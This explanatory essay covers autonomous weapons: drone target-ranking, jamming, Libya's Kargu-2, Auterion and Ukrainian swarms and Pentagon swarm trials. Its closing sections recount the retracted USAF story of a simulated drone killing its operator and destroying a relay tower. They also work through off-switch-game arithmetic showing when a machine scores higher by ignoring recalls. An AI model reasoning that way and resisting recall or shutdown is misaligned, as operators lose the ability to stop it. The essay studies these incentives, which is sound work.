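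Before the approach, the software ranks everything it has detected with a weighted formula, much as the rescue drone scored the hut, the ford and the scree. Scaleout has not published the weights. Suppose planners give a launcher a value of 10 and an engineering vehicle a value of 6, and the software multiplies value by confidence. If it is 90 per cent confident of both, the launcher scores 9 and the engineering vehicle 5.4, so the drone attacks the launcher. If fog lowers only its confidence in the launcher, to 50 per cent, the launcher scores 5 and the drone attacks the engineering vehicle. Scaleout acknowledges that heavy fog caused problems for its recognition models during the test.

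The ranking also changes during the mission, so if a more valuable target comes into view, the drone can switch to it without human approval. If the chosen vehicle disappears behind cover, the drone flies to its last known position and looks for it again. Another vehicle of the same type could have parked there in the meantime. The software would need a way to tell the two apart, and Scaleout's post does not describe one for this step.

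### What people set and what the software chose

People had made many of the important decisions in the January test before the drone took off. They drew the map it used, according to the headline of *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026). They also set the limits of the mission, pressed the button that started it and kept a pilot on standby, according to Tom's Hardware. TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* reports that the drone went for the most valuable target foreseen for the mission, so people had presumably decided in advance that an engineering vehicle was worth more than the other things it might find.

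The software identified the objects, estimated where they were, ranked them and selected one. It then guided the drone to the vehicle and completed the attack. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* describes a similar division of work, in which onboard logic selects targets using the mission's requirements and live data.

People decided that the drone should attack engineering vehicles first, and the software classified a particular object as one, so it is a little misleading to say that the drone decided to attack an engineering vehicle. On a test range, where somebody has parked the targets, the priority people set nearly determines what the drone attacks. Much more would depend on the software's classification in a town full of lorries and diggers.

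The standby pilot was only a failsafe, and Tom's Hardware reports that the drone completed its mission without needing communication. Hellander, in TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*, says that the recognition software ran "without connectivity". TecnoAndroid reports that the drone completed the task alone but that the operator could have intervened, so the drone presumably had a link that the software did not use.

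That would put the standby pilot on the loop, with a veto. If the search took 200 of the 320 seconds, the pilot had at most about two minutes between the end of the search and the explosion. This is longer than the roughly 15 seconds the Patriot operators had, but it only helps if the pilot can see which vehicle the software has ranked first and has an independent reason to doubt that choice. Scaleout wrote that there was "no operator in the loop during target pursuit". This is accurate if the pilot only had a veto, but it is easy to misread as meaning that nobody could have stopped the drone.

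Nordic Defence Sector's *How the industrial giants will scale up* describes ALMA as a concept. Stefan Löfström, marketing director of BAE Systems Bofors, told the magazine that the right safety arrangements must be in place before the Swedish Armed Forces receive new systems for field use. No army had ordered ALMA when Tom's Hardware reported on the test.

### Why jamming favours this design

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that a drone and its operator use, which breaks up the operator's picture and stops commands from getting through. Both sides in the war in Ukraine lose many drones to jamming. A drone that can find its own target keeps working when its link fails. It can also stay silent, which makes it harder to detect, because a radio transmission may reveal where the drone or its operator is. According to TecnoAndroid, several cheap Ukrainian attack drones already carry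 AI on board.

Jamming is a better argument for letting a drone finish an attack on its own than for letting it choose the target. In many designs, an operator picks out a vehicle on the video and the software then follows it for the last few hundred metres, where jamming is often worst. Both armies in Ukraine also fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect. Both methods let a person see and choose the target, though a cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

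Sweden has bought a system that pairs a scout drone with a separate loitering munition. In Nordic Defence Sector's *A dream come true*, the Danish manufacturer Nordic Wing says the scout finds and tracks targets and relays what it sees in real time, and the munition strikes them. A person can look at the scout's picture before the munition attacks. If an enemy jams the scout, the person loses that picture, so an army that expects heavy jamming will naturally prefer a drone that doesn't need to relay one.

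Hellander writes that a drone that loses its link gets no new instructions, no outside information and no coordination with the rest of the fleet. He calls targeting from a partial or out-of-date picture risky. If friendly troops enter the search area or a ceasefire begins, nobody can send the drone that information or call it back. It follows whichever lost-link behaviour people approved beforehand, and if that behaviour is "continue", an armed drone may go on to attack.

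The record of the decision may also disappear. Scaleout's software saves its detections on board and sends them when it has a link. The ALMA drone dropped its explosive, so it could in principle have brought its records home. A munition that dives into its target destroys its memory, and if the enemy jammed its link throughout the flight, no other copy exists. Investigators could still learn the search area, launch time and software version. They could not learn what else the drone had seen or by how much the chosen target had outscored the rest, whereas a handful of numbers was enough to explain why the rescue drone went to the hut.

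Hellander distinguishes operating without a connection, which he regards as a matter of resilience, from operating without human authority, which is a political, legal and ethical choice. The distinction is sound for a scout drone that keeps taking photographs after losing contact. It is harder to maintain for a weapon that chooses its target after losing contact, because people can exercise authority only before launch, when they don't yet know what the target will be.

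### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The lack of a record is one reason a well-known case from Libya remains disputed. The Turkish company STM makes the Kargu-2, a small loitering munition with four rotors. In 2020, Turkish-backed forces allied with the government in Tripoli drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. A United Nations panel of experts that monitors the arms embargo on Libya described the fighting in a March 2021 report.

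The panel wrote that Haftar's convoys and retreating troops had been "hunted down and remotely engaged" by combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It added that these systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity", and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

This does not establish that a Kargu-2 chose its own target. The word "or" leaves open which weapon did what, and "remotely engaged" could suggest that a person was at the controls. The passage about programming describes what the weapons could do without a link, but doesn't show that they lacked one at the time. The panel did not identify a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target, or anyone killed in such an attack. It was investigating who had sent weapons to Libya in breach of the embargo, and for that purpose the presence of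 the Kargu-2 mattered more than its settings.

At the end of May 2021, *New Scientist* reported that drones "may have" attacked people autonomously for the first time. Other outlets soon reported as fact that a drone had hunted down a person without orders. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, was more careful, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a flying killer robot had "quite possibly" been used in Libya.

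STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied this, telling *Nikkei Asia* that the drone cannot select a target and attack unless an operator pushes a button. STM had an interest in saying so, and had previously advertised the drone's autonomous abilities. His statement also leaves open whether the operator pushes the button before or after the drone finds a target. In the Swedish test, someone pushed a button before the drone had found anything.

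It is reasonable to conclude that Kargu-2s were in Libya and that the panel believed the drones could attack without a link to an operator. It is unknown whether one ever did so there. An autonomous attack looks the same from the ground as one an operator controls by video, and the wreckage may not show which mode the drone was in.

### Narrow targets on empty ground

Supporters of these weapons have their best argument when the target is hard to mistake for anything else and few civilians are nearby. Examples are a military radar transmitting in a desert and a hostile drone in the air, which has nobody on board. Quwa's *Nordic Air Defence Demonstrates Radio-Silent K100XR Drone Interceptor* describes a half-kilogram Swedish weapon that engages drones on its own by default and has an optional data link. A person might be too slow to approve each interception.

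People can also confine such a weapon to an area and a time. BAE Systems' *How AI can help frontline drone operators* describes a different product in which the AI controller works only within a set surveillance area, and the drones have geofences and collision avoidance that the controller can't override. As with the check that stops Perseverance's laser from firing at the rover, a mistake by the software that chooses the target does not also disable the limit. A limit of this kind would be a sensible requirement for any armed drone that searches on its own.

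It also matters what an army would use instead. An artillery crew that shells a map reference can't recall the shells or see who has just walked into the field, and the shells land whether or not a target is there. A drone that attacks only when it recognises a launcher might well kill fewer bystanders. If jamming rules out a drone with a live operator, artillery is a fairer comparison than a patient human observer with a perfect video feed.

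That comparison has a weakness, though. The artillery crew chose the field, so somebody could have checked it against a list of schools and hospitals, and a court could later ask whether they did. The drone's crew would have to check every place in their chosen area where the drone could attack, and there may be hundreds.

### What can change after launch

A geofence keeps the drone inside an area but does not stop people from entering it. The ALMA mission lasted little more than five minutes, and a bus travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 4.4 kilometres in that time. The bus could have been well outside the search area at launch and beside the target at impact.

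Opponents can fairly object that a vehicle's type is only part of what a soldier needs to know. An armoured engineering vehicle might be clearing mines from a road so that civilians can leave. Its crew might have surrendered, in which case the laws of war forbid attacking them, or medics might be treating them beside it. The five modules that Scaleout describes recognise a type of object, locate it, rank it, find it again and steer towards it. None of them checks for any of these circumstances, so an attack could be wrong even if the recognition model identified every vehicle correctly.

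Recognition is also less reliable in conditions unlike those the model was trained in. Hellander told an interviewer that a model trained in a desert will not work well in a city, according to TecnoAndroid. His company's solution is to retrain the models during an operation. A person labels the most useful new pictures, each military unit trains its model locally, and the units share the improvements without sharing the pictures. When one battalion encounters a new kind of camouflage, all the others benefit. But if that battalion labels a farm vehicle as a launcher, the others may receive the mistake too, and drones in many places could repeat it on the same day. Hellander says that updates need checking and auditing, and that a new model can run alongside the old one before an operator approves it.

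Enemy soldiers will also react once they know that a drone attacks vehicles of a certain shape. They can build decoys, cover the real vehicles or move their equipment in ordinary lorries. The attacking army must then either accept that its drones will miss more targets or widen the list of things they may attack, and each addition brings the list closer to including civilian vehicles.

The most direct remedy is to shorten the time between launch and attack. An army could send the drone only into an area that a scout had photographed in the last few minutes, and limit its search to a few minutes more. But the scout must be able to send the pictures back, and the jamming that makes an army want such a drone tends to block them.

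## Armed drone swarms under one operator

Auterion, an American drone software company, has cut the time between choosing a target and hitting it to seconds. It demonstrated this in 2026 on a farm in Maryland, with one operator and five drones. Katrina Manson watched the demonstration for Bloomberg, and InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) is a Ukrainian translation of her August article.

The operator launched five small quadcopters from a cornfield, and they formed a V. A working British tank from the Cold War, bought by Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, stood at the far end. On a handheld screen, the operator zoomed in on the lead drone's camera feed and selected five patches of pixels on the tank, one for each drone. He then lifted a safety cover and pressed a button. The drones flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the side of the tank one after another. They carried chalk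 instead of explosives, so the tank survived, but one of the drones caught fire.

### Where the operator's decision ends

By the time the operator pressed the button, he had decided to attack, chosen the tank, and chosen which part of it each drone should hit. He made no further decisions, and the software chose no targets of its own. It kept each chosen part in view and corrected the drone's course, and it would have followed the tank if the tank had moved.

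A small drone flying at 72 kilometres an hour covers 200 metres in ten seconds. A bus can travel about 140 metres in that time, compared with more than 4 kilometres during the Swedish drone's mission, so what the operator saw is still fairly accurate when the drones arrive. Software that tracks a patch of pixels would not detect the tank's crew climbing out to surrender, but a pilot steering a single drone by hand might not turn away in time either.

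The attack on the tank falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon because the operator had already chosen the target. The Swedish test probably falls inside it, because somebody pressed the button before the drone had found anything. A rule requiring a person to press a button before a strike would allow both.

Meier says a human commander currently always checks a target the AI has found and chosen before letting a drone strike it, but that the technology can already work without this check. He wants Auterion to be able to supply that capability if a customer asks, and says whether to use it is a political decision.

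### What Auterion's drones have done in Ukraine

Meier told Manson that drones with Auterion's technology had carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, and that AI had helped identify the target in hundreds of them. A representative of Ukraine's armed forces said they were unable to comment. The Russian-language outlet RTVI gives the same total but took it from the Bloomberg article, so it is not an independent source.

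Some outside evidence shows that the drones are in use. Military Times' *Jammed and confused* (2025), a report on a Pentagon trial of attack drones in Alaska, mentions that a Ukrainian manufacturer working with Auterion on the same project was not in Alaska and was flying its drones in operations in Ukraine. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, reprinted from The Economist, reports that Auterion has supplied Ukraine with tens of thousands of kits that let a drone navigate and lock on to a target.

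Neither report supports the figure of 6,000 or shows how much the software did in each strike. If AI helped to identify the target in only hundreds of cases, in most of the others a person probably picked out a vehicle and the drone followed it for the last part of the flight. That would still be autonomy, but much more limited than the phrase "autonomous strike" suggests.

Manson reported in August 2026 that Auterion's drones in Ukraine, too, still attacked one at a time rather than in swarms. The Economist had thought that spring that the company's swarm software might already be in use there.

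### Pasika, Swarmer and the V2U

Armies want swarms partly to reduce the number of people needed per drone. Even a very small drone can need a team of up to six to fly and maintain it, according to The Straits Times. Two Ukrainian systems and a Russian one reduce this work in different ways.

| System | What people decide | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Pasika (Ukraine) | The area to wait in, each target, and when to strike | Plans the route, flies there, circles and keeps the drones in contact |
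| Swarmer (Ukraine) | The target, which the operator finds with a scout drone | Sends the bomber drones to attack it |
| V2U (Russia) | Apparently the order of priority, before launch | Attacks in that order and takes over a target if the drone in front misses |
| Auterion's demonstration | The target, the point of impact for each drone, and when to strike | Flies the last 200 metres |

Sine Engineering, a company in Lviv, makes Pasika ("apiary"), a system that flies drones to an area and keeps them circling until the operator identifies targets and orders a strike. Sending drones to an area resembles the rescuer's order to "go to the hut". A Ukrainian operator with the call-sign Samosud said that Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for individually flown drones. This is one user's opinion, though he has no obvious reason to advertise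 the product.

Journalists reported the first success of Swarmer, another Ukrainian company, in September 2025. One operator used a scout to find a target, and two bombers then attacked it automatically. The company says it has since tested swarms of up to 25 drones. Swarmer (2026) also claims that its technology has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. The company does not say how many of those missions involved a swarm, and the count begins 17 months before the first reported swarm success, so it is poor evidence of how often swarms are used in combat.

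The drones in a V2U group watch one another. Each has wings of a different colour and a place in a queue. A red drone might attack the most important target and an orange one the second most important. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it attacks the first target instead. This method needs a clear view but no radio link between the drones, so it is useful when an enemy is jamming.

If a drone loses sight of the one in front, it may take that drone's target, and the drones behind it may each move up one target too. Suppose red, orange, yellow, green and blue drones are heading for five targets in that order, and smoke hides the red drone from the orange one. The orange drone attacks the first target, which the red drone is also about to hit. Yellow moves up to the second target, green to the third and blue to the fourth, and no drone attacks the fifth. All five cameras may have recognised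 every vehicle correctly. The mistake arose when one drone handed a target to the next, so better image recognition alone would not prevent it.

Auterion's swarm software, Nemyx, passes targets by radio instead. The drones attack in order of priority, and if one is lost, another takes over its target. A message can confirm that the first drone is still flying, which the V2U has to determine visually. But if jamming cuts the link, the remaining drones may be unable to distinguish a crashed drone from one that has stopped transmitting.

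Radio also limits swarm size, because the drones must keep sharing data as more are added. Some Ukrainian analysts thought in the spring that mature swarms of tens of drones were two or three years away. On 13 March 2026, Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones over a narrow front. The Straits Times reports only that swarms may have played a role, and a few hundred pilots flying one drone each could look much the same from the ground.

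### The Pentagon's Swarm Forge programme

The United States is trying to buy swarms through its Swarm Forge programme, which the Pentagon announced in January 2026. The programme's first live test took place at Camp Blanding, Florida, on 8 January. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm on American* (2026) describes four drones, one of which led the other three to a column of inflatable tanks. A single operator commanded all four. Auterion (2026) called the test a "global first", but a Pentagon official would not say whether the drones had used AI, or how. The three explosions came at nearly the same moment, which shows that the drones could coordinate their timing but is very little evidence of whether they could distinguish a tank from a tractor.

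The Pentagon's later call for proposals set a harder task. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026), each swarm needed at least four drones in the air together, with control software from more than one company, and had to complete a mission such as finding and striking a target. The Pentagon wanted "minimal operator intervention" but also "meaningful human command". The two are compatible if the operator makes a few decisions that matter, but not if "minimal" means approving whatever appears on the screen.

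The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs the programme, also asked for swarms that work "in a non-deterministic manner". Such a swarm may respond differently to the same order in the same place on different days. This would make it harder for both an enemy and its own commander to predict.

Jamison (2026), in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*, reports that 25 companies were chosen from 133 submissions for the next trial, at Camp Blanding from 22 to 26 June. (Manson says 27 companies.) Some came only to observe. The drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones in a realistic setting. Some drones proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups from the civilian side of the exercise, but the human commanders refused the targets. The official who described this to Manson thought the software had fallen back on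 earlier training to identify white Toyota Hiluxes in a desert.

The pickups were also parked outside the area where the drones were supposed to operate. A simple check of each proposed target against the map should have removed them before a commander saw them, so either the software had no such check or the check failed. A tired or busy commander would want both protections.

The official told Manson that people in these trials are *on* the loop, because a drone can find and attack a target autonomously while a commander confirms the choice. But if the drone must wait for that confirmation, most people would say the commander is *in* the loop. The important difference is whether the drone attacks when the commander doesn't answer.

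After the June trial, the official said that Auterion had done well but that no single company could yet do everything the Pentagon needed. Radio links and onboard computing power remained difficult. The Pentagon planned a third round for September, which would include launching several drones from one launcher.

ExecutiveGov's *Florida National Guard Tests UAS, C2 at Drone Crucible 26.3* describes an exercise at Camp Blanding from 26 September to 2 October 2026. The place and time fit the planned third round, and the host, the US National Drone Association, helped run the January test. But the article is about data-sharing between units and mentions neither Swarm Forge nor any swarm attack, so this may have been a different event. The June trial is therefore the latest Swarm Forge round with known results.

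### One fault in a thousand drones

The white pickups suggest how drones in a swarm could fail together. Drones with the same recognition software will tend to make the same mistake about the same vehicle, much as Waymo's cars all needed help during the same blackout.

If an army sends out 1,000 drones, and each has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking a civilian vehicle for a military one, the expected number of errors is 10, whether or not the drones share faults. If the errors are independent, their standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. Roughly 98 missions in 100 would then have between 4 and 17 errors, and about 0.15 per cent would have more than 20.

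If the drones share a fault, so that either all of them err or none do, 99 missions out of 100 have no errors. In the remaining one, all 1,000 drones misidentify their targets. In the middle row of the table, half of the expected errors come from a shared fault and half from independent mistakes.

| Errors among 1,000 drones | Expected number | Typical mission | Chance of no errors | Chance that all 1,000 err |
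|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | About 10 | 1 in 23,000 | Practically zero |
| Half shared | 10 | About 5 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Fully shared | 10 | None | 99% | **1%** |

This makes the more dangerous fleet look safer in trials. Over 20 test missions, the fleet with the fully shared fault has an 82 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 20) of making no errors, while the fleet with independent errors would make about 200. A buyer who compared the two records would very probably choose the more dangerous fleet.

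A fully shared fault is an extreme case. Real drones look at different vehicles from different angles, and a shadow or a tree may prevent some of them from making an error that others make. Real faults also appear under particular conditions, such as white pickups in a landscape the software wasn't trained on, rather than at random in one mission out of a hundred. A fault will probably recur under those conditions until somebody fixes it.

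This can happen to any drones that share software, even if they don't form a swarm, so the limits of radio networks offer little protection. ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order* describes a separate Pentagon programme to order 60,000 small attack drones from a handful of companies. If one company uses the same recognition software in all its drones, they could repeat a mistake in many places without exchanging a message.

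One large advantage of a shared fault is that engineers need to find it in only one drone. They can then correct the software and send the new version to the rest. A thousand separate faults would take far longer to find. This is a good reason to study every refused target, as the Pentagon says it wants companies to do. But the repair comes too late for the mission that revealed the fault, and a jammed drone may not receive it.

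An army could limit the damage by using recognition software from several companies, and Swarm Forge's demand for mixed swarms might encourage this. But if two companies trained their software on the same pictures, both programs could still misidentify the same vehicles.

Human approval worked in June, so it is the best-supported of the replies, but it becomes slow with 1,000 drones. If each drone proposed one target and the commander spent five seconds on each, approval would take 83 minutes, far longer than the batteries of the OFFSET drones lasted. A commander could approve targets in groups instead. A shared fault might even help, since a commander who notices one white pickup can refuse every target that looks like it. But one careless decision would then approve the whole group, and the commander would have to make it from whichever pictures the software showed first.

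### When two automated forces meet

Opposing forces could escalate a conflict by accident if their machines respond to each other's mistakes and the fighting grows before a commander on either side understands how it began. Scharre calls this a "flash war" in *Army of None*, after the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9 per cent. Prices recovered most of the loss within minutes, and a five-second automatic pause on a futures exchange helped stop the fall. Scharre worries that no outside body could impose a similar pause on two hostile armies.

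Two rules that each look cautious can together turn an accident into a battle neither army wants, even when the drones follow their instructions. Suppose each of two armies programs its drones to answer any loss by attacking with twice as many, in the hope of deterring the other. A drone crashes by accident, and the first army's software treats the crash as an attack and sends 2 drones. The other side answers with 4, the first with 8, and the tenth response involves 1,024. If each response takes 20 seconds, the escalation takes 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

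This example depends heavily on the 20-second figure. Share orders cross a market almost instantly, but drones can take minutes to reach a target. In the August 2026 trials for the Pentagon's 60,000-drone order, one scenario required drones to find and strike a target from 15 kilometres away. At 100 kilometres an hour, that flight takes 9 minutes, so ten responses would take an hour and a half. The two armies would also have used up more than 2,000 drones, since most attack drones fly only once. Commanders would have time to notice and to telephone one another, if they were willing to. The danger is greater where opposing forces already share a stretch of sky or sea, or where they use missiles.

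RAND, an American research institute, studied the problem with a wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players managed a fictional crisis in East Asia in which both sides had autonomous forces, and the speed of those forces led to escalation that the players had not intended. The game is more informative than a calculation with invented rules, because people made the choices. But the weapons and the crisis were also invented, and a single game can't show how likely unintended escalation is in a real dispute.

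Requiring human approval before each attack would slow the exchange to the pace of human decisions. In the doubling example, a commander who saw the report of a crashed drone could decline to respond. But RAND's players signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. A government can switch off the approval requirement, and it may have the strongest reason to do so in the middle of a crisis, when approval would be most useful.

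Machines can also make restraint easier, because losing them kills nobody. In June 2019, Iran shot down an unmanned American surveillance aircraft. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected 150 deaths would have been disproportionate to the loss of a drone. His decision supports this point, though he had time to think about it. No publicly known war has begun or grown because two autonomous forces reacted to each other, so the argument that a flash war could happen still rests on a stock-market crash, a game and plausible reasoning.

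### Whether a large swarm is a weapon of mass destruction

Kallenborn, the analyst who wrote about the Kargu-2, argues that fully autonomous armed swarms belong with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons because they combine mass harm with poor control. Enough drones can kill a great many people, and without human control over individual strikes, nobody can ensure that the drones spare civilians.

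In 1948, a United Nations commission set a standard that covers atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, along with future weapons "comparable in destructive effect". In explosive force, a swarm of small drones falls far short of a nuclear weapon. If each drone carries 2 kilograms of explosive, 1,000 of them carry 2 tonnes, while the Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tonnes. Matching that would take 7.5 million such drones.

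However, total explosive power is a poor measure of how deadly guided weapons are. A large bomb releases most of its energy into empty space, while a drone can carry a small charge directly to a person. If half of 1,000 drones each killed one person, 500 people would die. The 1995 attack on the Tokyo underground with sarin, a chemical weapon, killed fewer than 20. Kallenborn's comparison is therefore more reasonable for chemical weapons than for nuclear ones. It is still hypothetical, since no army is known to have used a fully autonomous swarm to kill hundreds of people.

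Batteries limit how far a small drone can fly, and a heavier payload shortens the flight. Ukraine got around this in June 2025 by hiding more than a hundred small drones in lorries and launching them close to air bases deep inside Russia. China is developing Jiutian, a 10-tonne aircraft meant to release 100 smaller drones, according to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*. Governments can evidently find ways to carry a swarm long distances, although a lorry or a large aircraft gives the defender something to look for.

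Armed swarms are also still small. Auterion has flown two groups of 11 drones at once, and Swarmer's largest reported test used 25. The 1,000-drone attack in the examples is far larger than anything either company has shown, and the OFFSET exercises suggest that many of the drones would fail to take off or lose contact. This reply will probably weaken with time, because it depends on radio and computing problems that several governments are paying companies to solve.

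Defenders can jam the drones' radio links, shoot at them, or transmit false satellite signals to misdirect them. False signals do little against a drone that navigates by camera, which is one of the methods sought for Swarm Forge. Jamming is hard to practise because it interferes with aircraft guidance and mobile phones. The American military can test it only in very particular circumstances, and recent exercises mostly tried other ways to bring drones down cheaply (Defense One, 2026). Lasers could in principle destroy many drones for little money per shot. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon IDs companies and systems that will participate in high-energy laser ‘shoot-off’*, reported on 16 November that the Pentagon had named the entrants for a laser contest against drone targets. Until such contests produce results, it is hard to say how much of a large swarm a city's defences would stop.

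Kallenborn's category also excludes any swarm whose targets a person selects, such as the five drones in Maryland, whose operator chose the tank. But Meier says the technology could already run without a human check, so a software change might be enough to move the same drones into the category. Inspectors could not tell from the outside of a drone whether its software still requires a person to approve the target, whereas they can find nerve agent in a shell by taking a sample.

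## The story of the drone that attacked its operator

The Harpy, the Swedish test drone and the Ukrainian swarms all go after the kinds of target people set for them. In May 2023, an American officer told a conference about an armed drone that had attacked its operator. He withdrew the story within days of its publication, but its reasoning is worth checking.

Colonel Tucker Hamilton was the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. He had helped develop a system that takes control of an F-16 fighter to stop it hitting the ground, and was working on F-16s that fly themselves. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, a long write-up of the London conference, covered his talk near the end. The heading was a question about whether Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, was already here.

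In the Society's account, the Air Force had trained an AI-controlled drone in simulation to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. The drone earned points for destroying a site, and a human gave the final go or no-go. Sometimes the operator said no, and the drone earned no points. So the drone killed the operator, who in Hamilton's words "was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". The trainers then took points away for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

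### One night in June

The story spread on the evening of Thursday 1 June, when the news site Vice published it. Channel 4's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, ‘Kills’ Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*, a fact-check named after Vice's headline, reports that the Vice article drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours. Insider and Fox News ran similar headlines.

Vice revised its story overnight (*AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*). At 8:37 p.m. the editors put quotation marks around "kills" to make clear that nobody had died. At 12:55 a.m. they added a denial from the Air Force. At 7:30 a.m. they added a statement from the Society that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to", Hamilton said, because the outcome was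 plausible anyway.

Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek also said that no such simulation had taken place, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). She suggested that people had taken the colonel's remarks out of context. That is less convincing than his own explanation, because context would not much change the meaning of "we were training it in simulation".

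Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) could not establish who devised the thought experiment or check every simulation the Air Force or its partners may have run. But the only known source for the claim that the test took place has withdrawn it, so no evidence remains that it happened.

The BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test* reports that specialists in defence and AI were sceptical before the correction. Some people on social media suggested that any such test was more likely a scripted scenario than a drone learning as it went along. This is plausible, because a programmer has to put the operator and the tower into the simulation as things the drone can destroy before it can learn to attack its operator.

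The story is also inconsistent about the operator's role. If the drone needed the operator's approval to fire, killing the operator would have gained it nothing, because nobody would have been left to approve. The attack helps the drone only if it may fire unless somebody objects. Hamilton's drone therefore had an operator on the loop, with a veto, although the Society's account reads as if the operator was in the loop. Designers can remove the supposed incentive by requiring such a weapon to hold fire until the operator approves.

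### What a recall costs a machine that is sure of its goal

Suppose a machine's software gives 100 points for completing a task and none for leaving it unfinished, and estimates a 20 per cent chance that the operator will recall the machine halfway. The machine can expect 80 points (0.8 × 100) if it obeys recalls and 100 if it ignores them, because it then always finishes. Software that picks the option with the higher expected score will ignore the recall, without any hatred of the operator or fear of being switched off. Hamilton's reasoning is sound to that extent.

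A penalty for disobedience can reverse the result, but only if it exceeds the whole value of the task. With a penalty of *k* points for ignoring a recall, the machine's expected score from ignoring recalls is 100 − 0.2*k*, which is less than 80 only when *k* is more than 100. If somebody later raises the task's value to 300 because the task has become urgent, a penalty of 150 no longer works. In Hamilton's story, the trainers also penalised the wrong thing. They took away points for killing the operator but not for acting against the operator's decision, so the drone could still gain by cutting off communication with the operator.

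One could instead give the machine 100 points whenever somebody recalls it. Obeying the recall and ignoring it are then worth the same, so the machine has no reason to resist or to cooperate. Researchers led by Nate Soares had found that this kind of compensation, at best, left a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a robot that tries to do what is valuable for a person but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

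Suppose the task is worth +100 to the operator with probability 0.8 and −200 with probability 0.2, perhaps because civilians may have entered the area. The operator recalls the machine in exactly the bad cases. If the machine obeys, its expected score is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0, or 80. If it ignores recalls, its expected score is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200, or 40. Obeying is now better by 40 points, although recalls are as frequent as before.

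Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the person always chooses correctly, the robot's incentive to wait is the smaller of the expected value of the good cases (here 80) and the expected harm of the bad ones (here 40). Neither can be negative, so the robot never gains by disabling its off switch. If it considers both good and bad outcomes possible, it does strictly better by leaving the switch alone.

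This result requires the machine to be uncertain about the task and to treat a recall as evidence about it. If the machine is just as uncertain but treats recalls as random, obeying them ends one mission in five whether the task is good or bad, and the expected value falls to 0.8 × 40, or 32.

| What the software assumes | Obeying recalls | Ignoring them |
|---|---|---|
| The task is certainly worth 100, and 20% of missions bring a recall | 80 | 100 |
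| The task may be harmful, and recalls come exactly when it is | 80 | 40 |
| The task may be harmful, but recalls come at random | 32 | 40 |

The software in the first row in effect treats every recall as a mistake, because it operates as if the task were certain to be worth completing. That is a strange assumption to build into a machine whose operator may know about a ceasefire or a bus full of passengers. Designers can build it in without stating it, by giving the software a fixed score for finishing the task.

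### When the operator is wrong

A real operator sometimes recalls a machine for no good reason and sometimes fails to recall it when she should. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e* in either case, a machine that obeys her scores 80 − 120*e* on average. At an error rate of 10 per cent that is 68, compared with 40 for ignoring her. The two scores are equal at an error rate of one in three, and above that rate the machine scores higher by ignoring her.

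The more confident the machine is in its task, the less error it takes to reach that point.

| Machine's confidence that the task is good | Ignoring recalls | Obeying an operator who errs 10% of the time | Error rate above which ignoring scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 68 | 33% |
| 95% | 85 | 84.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 97 | 88.9 | 2% |

The machine's reason to resist comes mainly from unnecessary recalls, such as those of a nervous operator who keeps calling it back from good tasks. If an operator never recalls the machine wrongly but misses every bad case, the value of obeying her falls only to 40, the same as ignoring her. She is useless as a safeguard, but the machine gains nothing by resisting her.

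Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's purpose is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child a big red off switch. Robot operators have better judgment than toddlers, but they also make mistakes. The Waymo that passed a school bus in Austin would have done better to disregard the remote agent's answer. But a machine that can overrule an operator's wrong answers can also overrule correct ones.

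In most of their analysis of human error, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people choose wrongly mainly when little is at stake, and that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) called such assumptions typically unrealistic and dropped them. It showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, whatever the robot believes and whatever pattern human errors follow.

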